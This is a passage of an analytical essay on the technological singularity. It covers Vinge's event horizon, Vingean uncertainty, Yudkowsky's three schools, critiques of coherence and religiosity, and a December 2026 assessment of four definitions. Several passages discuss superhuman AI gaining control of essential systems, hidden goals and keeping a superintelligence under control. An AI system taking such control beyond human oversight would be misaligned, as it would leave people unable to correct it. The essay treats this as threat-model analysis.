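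If Sullivan is right, people already live among superhuman intelligences, such as firms, and can still predict a good deal. An economist who doesn't know how a bakery makes its decisions can predict that bread will cost more after the price of flour doubles. However, firms are made of people, who work at human speed and can explain what they are doing, so firms are better evidence about large groups of human minds than about minds of another kind.

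Sullivan also saw that whether a future lies beyond the horizon depends on what people want to predict. If direct links between brains dissolved individual humans into a "soup of thinking abilities", no novelist could write about the result, but an economist might record only "a modest increase in GNP".

### What people might still predict

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that unpredictability is a very strong claim. Its supporters hold that people do not know, and cannot find out, what lies beyond the singularity. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of creating superintelligence to another. Bostrom gave three examples of things people might predict anyway.

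Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because more matter and energy would help with almost any large aim. This reasoning fails for a machine whose aims need few resources or require it to stay where it is. Vinge had suggested that other civilisations might be too strange for humans to interact with, which would explain why nobody has found any. Bostrom disagreed, but if he is right about expansion, there must be another reason why astronomers see no such spheres. Perhaps civilisations that get this far are very rare.

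Bostrom's second example was economic behaviour. If many independent agents compete, some of what they do should be predictable from economic rationality. Even a brilliant trader who always sells below cost will run out of money. But Bostrom suspected there might be only one dominant agent, in which case competition would be little help in predicting its behaviour.

The third was the values of the people who build the machine. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would keep the basic values its makers gave it and would have the power to reshape the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, each giving a "track" that the future might follow. This depends on the makers giving the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. He added that knowing the machine's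 values might not be enough. Someone who knew that it would maximise pleasure might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter does so, or to imagine what living in that world would feel like.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also took part in the discussion, took prediction to mean giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, a future is completely unpredictable only if every possibility is equally likely, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Some possibilities can be excluded. Superintelligent machines will almost certainly not send signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient method of solution. Nielsen was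 less sure that anyone could forecast social and political institutions, which matter more to most people.

Hanson saw "no sharp horizon". He thought people's view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", and that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. A gradual fade and a sharp horizon should affect the accuracy of forecasts differently. Suppose forecasters answer yes-or-no questions about dates up to thirty years away. With a gradual fade, they might get 90 percent right for next year, 75 percent for ten years ahead and 60 percent for thirty. With a sharp horizon, their accuracy would hold up fairly well until the critical date and then drop to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

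### Vingean uncertainty

The argument for the strong version of the event horizon comes from chess. Anyone who could always predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Anyone who plays worse must therefore sometimes fail to predict them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers who make a program better at chess than they are give up the ability to foresee its exact moves. They could still find out the moves by running a copy of the program, so the limit applies to people without a machine's help.

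Yudkowsky attributed this argument to the Event Horizon school, but he does not accept its conclusion. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, yet they knew it would try to win and would probably succeed. The article *Vingean uncertainty* uses his term for this state of mind, in which people become less sure of a program's actions but more sure of the outcome as the program improves.

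An observer can predict the outcome of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. The article explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. An observer with no idea what Deep Blue will play might give each of 20 moves a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. On any one turn, the observer's predictions for the two players are the same. But the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the game. If only one move in 20 were good on each of 40 turns, RandomBlue would find them all about once in 10⁵² games.

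An unexpected move also leads to different predictions for the two. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, a sensible observer concludes that it has probably found an advantage that the observer missed, and becomes more confident that it will win. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer expects it to lose sooner.

Such predictions depend on knowing the player's goal. In one form of chess, the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If somebody secretly set Deep Blue to play that game, an observer who expected it to win at ordinary chess would be badly wrong, and more so the better it played. The *Event horizon thesis* therefore limits the prediction to cases where people can tell what a superintelligence's goals will be.

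People can sometimes infer a little without knowing the final goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. In very simple games, such as noughts and crosses, people may already know the best moves, so no machine can surprise a good player by playing better.

An observer who knows a machine's goal can still predict only part of what will happen. Someone who expects Deep Blue to win can't say which pawns will survive, and in a world run by superhuman minds, most people would be in the position of the pawns. If two machines as strong as Deep Blue play each other, an observer may be unable to predict even the winner. In the story of the town that ran out of bread, everyone knew what the lending, electricity and distribution systems were for. The shortage came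 from how the systems reacted to one another, which nobody could have predicted from their separate goals.

The same limit would apply to the machines. A machine that builds a more capable successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, as Arbital points out. If so, each generation would have its own horizon, much as Lorrey thought.

### Altman's claim to be past the horizon

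Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that people argued fiercely about this claim on social media.

Altman can't have meant that prediction had failed, because he makes many predictions in the essay. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could produce new insights, and thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The forecast for 2026 was right, since Claude contributed new ideas to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was checked in Lean that November. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, which is closer to Hanson's fog than to a wall.

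Altman may have meant a point of no return. This fits the physics better, since a traveller who falls into a large black hole notices nothing on crossing the horizon, and Altman remarked that the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". But he gives little reason to think people could no longer turn back. He calls for them to work out how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and to decide what limits to place on the systems' use, which assumes they still have choices. Yudkowsky had made a similar announcement in the 1998 debate, where he wrote that humanity "passed the point of no return in 1996" because it already had the resources to build a superhuman mind.

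Fortune took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is the reading the essay best supports. Altman says existing tools will help researchers build better AI and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he grants that no system had yet rewritten its own code without human help. If so, his claim is about the start of an intelligence explosion, and "event horizon" is a misleading name for it. He also describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly made the same point in objecting to treating any date as special.

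In *What the Singularity Actually Means*, Miessler argues that saying the singularity is close is a claim about forecasting, so AI systems' test scores are almost no evidence for it. The record of past forecasts is better evidence. In Todd's comparison, forecasters did much better on the economy than on mathematics.

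## Whether the notion is coherent

The record of past forecasts can count for or against the singularity only if the claim about prediction makes sense, and critics have doubted that since the 1990s. Some think the claim contradicts itself. Others think it is too vague or has too little content to argue about, fear that it would paralyse anyone who believed it, or see it as a religious idea in technical language.

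### Knowing that nothing can be known

Vinge told Kelly in 1995 that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Taken literally, the statement refutes itself, because anyone who knows that the later world will be unknowable already knows something about it.

Most statements about ignorance cover only some facts, so they don't contradict themselves. A forecaster in London can say in January that nobody knows whether it will rain on 14 July, and still expect that day to be warmer than today. The claim that people today can't work out what superhuman minds will do also covers only some facts, so it isn't contradictory.

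A harder problem is how anyone could support the strong claim. To show that people could not understand superhuman minds, Vinge had to describe those minds. He assumed that they would be far above humans, as humans are above goldfish, and that they would copy and merge parts of themselves. If people could know nothing about such minds, they could not know these things either, and his argument would lose its premises. In 1998, after listing reasons for his intuition, Vinge himself admitted that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like.

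Vinge also kept describing the world after the singularity. In the debate among Finney and colleagues, he said that he liked to speculate about it, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". One of his most detailed descriptions is in a short essay for a 1996 British science-fiction convention, which he attached to his replies to Hanson's commentators. He wrote that people fear the post-human era because they reason from how humans treat animals. He thought bacteria and business corporations were better models. Bacteria pass genes to one another across species, so a losing strain's solutions can survive in other strains. When a company fails, its staff usually take their knowledge elsewhere. Vinge imagined billions of reasoning machines, many of them superhuman, that would combine to solve a hard problem and then split into smaller minds. The losers in any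 competition would go on taking part. He thought such a world would frighten people because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but that it need not be cruel.

Vinge presented this scenario as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a smiley to acknowledge the joke, and he warned that his conjectures in the replies did not all fit together. A scenario need not be a prediction, but the essay also predicts that the bacterial and corporate models will be "much more appropriate" than the animal one.

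The charge of self-contradiction holds for what Vinge told Kelly, but not for his milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less understandable than past progress. Someone can consistently accept the milder claim and think that bacteria are a better guide to that world than zoo animals.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Bostrom had asked whether a singularity has happened if superintelligence arrives and people can still predict its effects. Vinge's 1987 text suggests that it has not, and his 2007 text that it has. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the trouble went well beyond Vinge, because people were using one word for three separate theses:

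| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event Horizon | technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be different in kind | nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do |
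| Intelligence Explosion | smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still | each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size |

The core claims support one another. If technology accelerates, people will improve on human intelligence sooner. The improved minds can then design better ones, and a world full of them would probably be very strange.

The strong claims conflict. Suppose somebody extends Moore's law to predict the computers of 2099. According to the strong Event Horizon claim, this is impossible, because minds smarter than the forecaster's will have designed those computers. According to the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, the forecast is far too low, because such minds would improve computers faster than people ever did. These two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, because anyone who says that self-improvement will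 continue until it reaches physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do.

Yudkowsky compared the last strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends heavily on how many further reactions each one triggers on average. If 100 improvements each lead to an average of 1.1 more, the fiftieth round after them contains about 11,700. If each leads to only 0.9, the process dies out after about 1,000 improvements in all. Someone could accept the core claim, that smarter minds make smarter minds, and still expect the process to die out.

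Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mashed different schools of thought about the singularity together into "Singularity paste". He thought a school needed premises leading to a conclusion, not just a definition. In his view, an old definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest failed this test because nothing interesting followed from it.

Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, disagrees with this sorting and places Vinge in the Intelligence Explosion school as much as in the Event Horizon school. Vinge's 1993 paper supports Danaylov, since in it Vinge calls the runaway the essence of the singularity.

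*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) defends the term by identifying three features in every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. These features describe what Vinge expected better than what he required, because he allowed for a soft takeoff lasting years. They do not fit Hall's 2006 definition, which never mentions acceleration and under which machines could gain control gradually. They also do not answer Bostrom, because people can foresee a sharp break in history. Swedes knew beforehand the date in 1967 when their country would switch overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right.

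Sandberg identifies further distinctions that can cause people to misunderstand one another. A singularity may be local, if one small group pulls ahead, or global, if the whole economy changes. It may also take place at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Combined with the nine meanings he lists, these distinctions give 72 possible singularities, though some combinations make little sense. He reports that some critics want people to stop using the term.

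The ambiguity of "singularity" doesn't make any one of the theses incoherent, but it does harm when an argument changes subject halfway through. A writer may show that computers have improved exponentially for decades and then conclude that nobody can foresee life in 2045. The evidence supports accelerating change, but the conclusion is about an event horizon. If writers named the claim they meant, Bostrom's question would matter much less, because people could report that superintelligence had arrived and that prediction was still possible without deciding what to call it.

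### Hanson's charge of emptiness

Hanson organised the 1998 discussion partly to avoid this ambiguity. He complained during the debate that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Conversations turned into lists of possibilities, and nobody examined any one view for long. He hoped to prevent this by concentrating on the ideas of Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity".

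Vinge sent the list his two claims, one about creating superhuman intelligence and the other about progress becoming less understandable. Hanson gave up about half an hour later. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast the changes would follow, but he did not make them part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

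The last part is unfair. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge had explained why he expected a fast transition and named several signs to watch for, such as the best research organisations no longer running short of scientists and engineers.

The concept also has some content, because it could turn out to be false. If superhuman minds existed and people followed their inventions as easily as they followed the steam engine, Vinge's second claim would be wrong.

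But Hanson was right that the concept is thin. Vinge never says how much less understandable progress would be, so a very small loss would satisfy his second claim. Hanson himself expected new kinds of mind to make the future somewhat harder to foresee, and could have agreed to that claim as it stands. The two men disagreed about how much harder it would become and how quickly, and Vinge's two claims specify neither. Danaylov, after collecting definitions by sixteen writers, concludes that people use the term "to show (or hide) our own ignorance".

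A fuller statement gives critics more to work with. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's idea into three events:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent than humans.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, the probability of the singularity is

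p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen argues that nobody understands minds well enough to be nearly certain about any of these steps. He therefore thinks a reasonable person could put p(A) and p(B|A) anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and p(C|B) between 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the highest gives 73 percent. For people with more moderate views, he suggests a range of roughly 1 to 50 percent. Someone who is now certain of A would get between 2 and 81 percent if the other ranges stayed the same.

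Critics who use the formula have to say which step they reject. More, for instance, accepted A but doubted that B would come quickly. The formula also leaves out some ways a singularity could happen. Vinge allowed for biologically enhanced humans and for slow transitions, so C might happen without A or B. In that case, the probability of C would be higher than the product. "Unrecognisable" is also no easier to measure than "less understandable".

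According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the assumptions behind the singularity narrative "have not been investigated in detail", despite some efforts. This is too harsh about growth, which Thorstad and Ord have examined closely, but fair about the claim about understanding, which still relies mostly on comparisons with animals.

### Steering without a forecast

Bostrom objected in 1998 on practical grounds that if nothing could be known about what follows the singularity, trying to steer it would be pointless. Sandberg said that people who used unknowability to end discussions were like believers who say "It is the Will of God". Hanson quoted this remark and added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked people for trying to analyse the world after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

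Vinge sided with the people doing the analysis, though he didn't rebuke anyone. He called speculation about superhumans fun, and said that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". He did not explain why the speed mattered, but presumably a slow transition would give people time to act on their conclusions.

Vinge's 1993 paper contains two ideas that are hard to combine. He argues that if the singularity can happen, it will, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Yet he also says that people start the process, and so have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compares this to setting off an avalanche with a small push, and admits that the right push may be unclear.

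The two ideas are compatible if people can't choose whether the avalanche falls but can influence where it goes. Influencing its path requires only a little knowledge of the slope. Suppose there are two ways of building the first superhuman mind, and the builders give each a 50 percent chance of ending well for humanity. They have no reason to prefer either. If further study raises the figure for one of them to 51 percent, they should choose that one. With 8 billion lives at stake, the extra percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, even if the builders can predict nothing else. Similarly, parents can't foresee a baby's career, but they know that lead paint in the nursery could harm the child.

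Bostrom's objection therefore refutes total unknowability but not the milder claim. Vinge did not always keep to the milder claim. In a 2007 talk, he called long-term thinking impractical in a singularity future, but he also urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space, which he said would probably matter in such a future too, though "embedded in inconceivabilities". If he could expect that much, some long-term planning was practical.

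Many of the initial conditions also come before the wall, where ordinary forecasting still works. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two countries with military programs to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever finishes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours both take enormous risks. He thought this might cause human extinction. One can see the danger by understanding generals and politicians, without knowing anything about superhuman minds. Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer.

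The choice among Vinge's four routes is another initial condition. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building machines, but after listing possible projects he was no longer sure. He reasoned that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

How much this matters depends on whether great intelligence brings good behaviour. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points out that arguments for the danger of superintelligence depend on the assumption that it does not. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have thought that more rational beings would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. If so, even a superintelligence built carelessly might behave well. But nobody has shown that this is true of machines, and a builder who wrongly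 relies on it may be unable to correct the mistake.

In his April 2005 talk, Vinge described a way to prepare without relying on a single forecast. The planner chooses a few very different futures, works out which early signs would point to each, and watches for them. Vinge used four, three of them based on what might happen to Moore's law. He conceded that some surprises would fall outside all four, but preferred this approach to "betting the farm on one vision of the future".

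*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between what the philosopher Karl Popper called technological prediction and prophecy. A technological prediction states what people must do to get a certain result, such as how strong a shelter must be to survive a storm, while a prophecy states what will happen whatever they do. Vinge is close to prophecy when he says that the singularity will happen if it can, but he is trying to make a technological prediction when he looks for the right way to influence it.

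### Apocalypse and salvation

Predictions of a singularity invite comparison with religion. In 1998 the novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of people who hoped to rise above the human condition. They once relied on prayer and discipline, and in the twentieth century some turned to eugenics, nuclear power or space colonies. Brin said that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society, but he also thought a singularity highly likely. Vinge accepted the comparison as a warning. He suspected that he had come to the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and wrote that thinkers who deny any such bias are at least deceiving themselves.

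In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More worried about how belief in the singularity would affect people's conduct. He warned that the idea would attract people who wanted to be saved, especially if they expected it on a certain date as the inevitable result of other people's work. He knew advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time. He said Vinge's phrase about throwing away all the previous rules came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". In some Christian traditions, the rapture is the moment when God suddenly takes the saved to a better place.

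Kurzweil also disliked passivity, but he reversed the comparison with religion. He suggested that people may long for salvation in order to anticipate the singularity, and that religions have hijacked that longing. He offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how evolution could have prepared people for an event that had never happened.

The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling was a harsher critic. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2004) summarises, he said believers were so "mesmerized" by a smooth line on a graph that they saw no need to motivate voters or raise funds. He also named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as earlier events that had felt like singularities. The bomb had seemed to open a new era, but he thought it had since become just another of the world's tools and problems.

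In a column for the science-fiction magazine Locus (2007), Cory Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse", in which people have so much progress that they run out of it. According to the column, Vinge's singularity comes when people can upload their minds into software, after which nothing is predictable because everything is possible. Vinge's texts don't support this. He thought the simplest kind of uploading would produce only weak superhumanity, and he agreed with Nielsen that some clear goals would remain unattainable. Yudkowsky used the name "Apocalyptism" for the version people invent after hearing about the singularity at third hand, in which some nerds expect an enormous but unspecified event.

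A belief can resemble religion and still be true. In August 1945, accurate reports that a single flash had destroyed a city sounded like stories of fire from heaven.

The resemblance does affect how much one should trust the believers. Suppose a woman gives the singularity a 10 percent chance and then learns that an intelligent friend believes in it. If the friend would accept a claim of this kind 50 percent of the time when it was true and only 5 percent of the time when it was false, she should raise her estimate to 53 percent. But if the idea is so comforting that the friend would accept it 45 percent of the time even when it was false, she should raise it only to 11 percent. Wishful thinking makes the friend's belief almost worthless as evidence, but a critic who wants to lower her estimate below 10 percent still has to find a fault in the arguments.

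Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's 1998 case that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, but noted that many of the most successful ideologies combine these two claims, whether or not they are true. "But ... sometimes the combo assertion is true!" he added, and recommended comparing events with scenarios as they happened. Nielsen thinks people scorn the singularity mainly because it sounds like science fiction, which he calls a superficial reason. More's warning is good for believers who have stopped exercising, but it is not a reason to reject the idea.

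### Four definitions in December 2026

Most of Vinge's 2005 to 2030 window has passed, and AI systems now do some things that no human has managed.

Vinge's 1993 definition comes closest to being met, because it counts people whose links with computers make them superhumanly intelligent. Levent Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no unaided mathematician had done in 167 years. One could argue that the singularity has begun if the pair counts as one mind, but Alpöge had not mastered Claude's part of the proof, so Claude was more like a brilliant colleague than an extension of his mind. Vinge also wrote that every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, but that standard is too broad to define the singularity, since the printing press would meet it.

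For the machine route, Vinge required computers that are "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent. No agreed test exists for being awake. To show superhuman intelligence, a machine would have to outperform the best people in most fields, including on long projects where it chooses the problem itself. The Riemann proof does not show this, because Alpöge guided the work and supplied one of its main ideas. The 2007 definition is stricter, and would not be met if people remained better in even one field, such as writing novels.

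The signs Vinge told people to watch for are mixed. Developers train AI systems, as he expected, and OpenAI reportedly ran 10,000 of them on one problem, which suggests that a leading laboratory need not run short of researchers. In 1993 Vinge also expected automation to replace people in higher and higher jobs until there was true technological unemployment, but according to Todd, AI has not yet had a large effect on employment.

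Under Hall's definition, it is clearer that the singularity has not happened. At the end of 2025 AI helped with 5.7 percent of work tasks, which is far from controlling the essential processes of people's lives. Forecasters also predicted the economy well, and a singularity of Hall's kind should have made them fail. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a surprise, but nobody's food or electricity depended on it. This conclusion would change if people's forecasts got much worse because superior machines were making the final decisions about things like credit and power. Hall wrote in The Futurist in 2006 that this future "may be even nearer than Ray Kurzweil has predicted", and it could still arrive that early.

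Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. No one built one in that century, and no machine now far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. AI systems already help to build their successors, so the loop of self-improvement he described has started, but it may not grow into an intelligence explosion.

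Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress, which are improving software, improving chip technology and building more chip factories. Software has the shortest delays and factories the longest. The most direct test of Good's claim would hold the supply of computing power fixed and measure whether software improves faster as AI does more of the research. If it didn't, an explosion might still come once AI was also improving chips and building factories, so a decade of slow software progress would not refute the claim.

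Kurzweil put the start of his singularity in 2045, so by his own forecast it should not have happened yet. His definition is also the broadest. Danaylov quotes Kurzweil as saying that the period will transform the ideas that give life meaning, "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". AI has changed some businesses, but people still age and die much as they did. The word "irreversibly" is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe at the time whether a change is irreversible. Historians in 2060 might decide that the period began in 2026, based on evidence that does not exist yet.

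None of these definitions is clearly met today, but they could give different answers before Vinge's deadline:

| Suppose that before 2030 ... | Vinge (2007) | Hall | Good | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a laboratory builds a mind better than people at everything and keeps it sealed | yes | no | the machine exists, but no explosion | no |
| machines design better and better AI systems at great speed, but none can write a good novel | no | only if they also run essential processes | an explosion, but no ultraintelligent machine | only if daily life changes too |
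| superior specialist systems run credit, power and food, and nobody can predict what they will do | no | yes | no | perhaps |
| huge numbers of machines with merely human ability transform work and medicine for good | no | no | no | yes |

A government that watched only AI systems' scores on difficult tests might notice the first two developments in time. It could easily miss the third, because the systems might take over loan offices and power stations one at a time without their scores rising.
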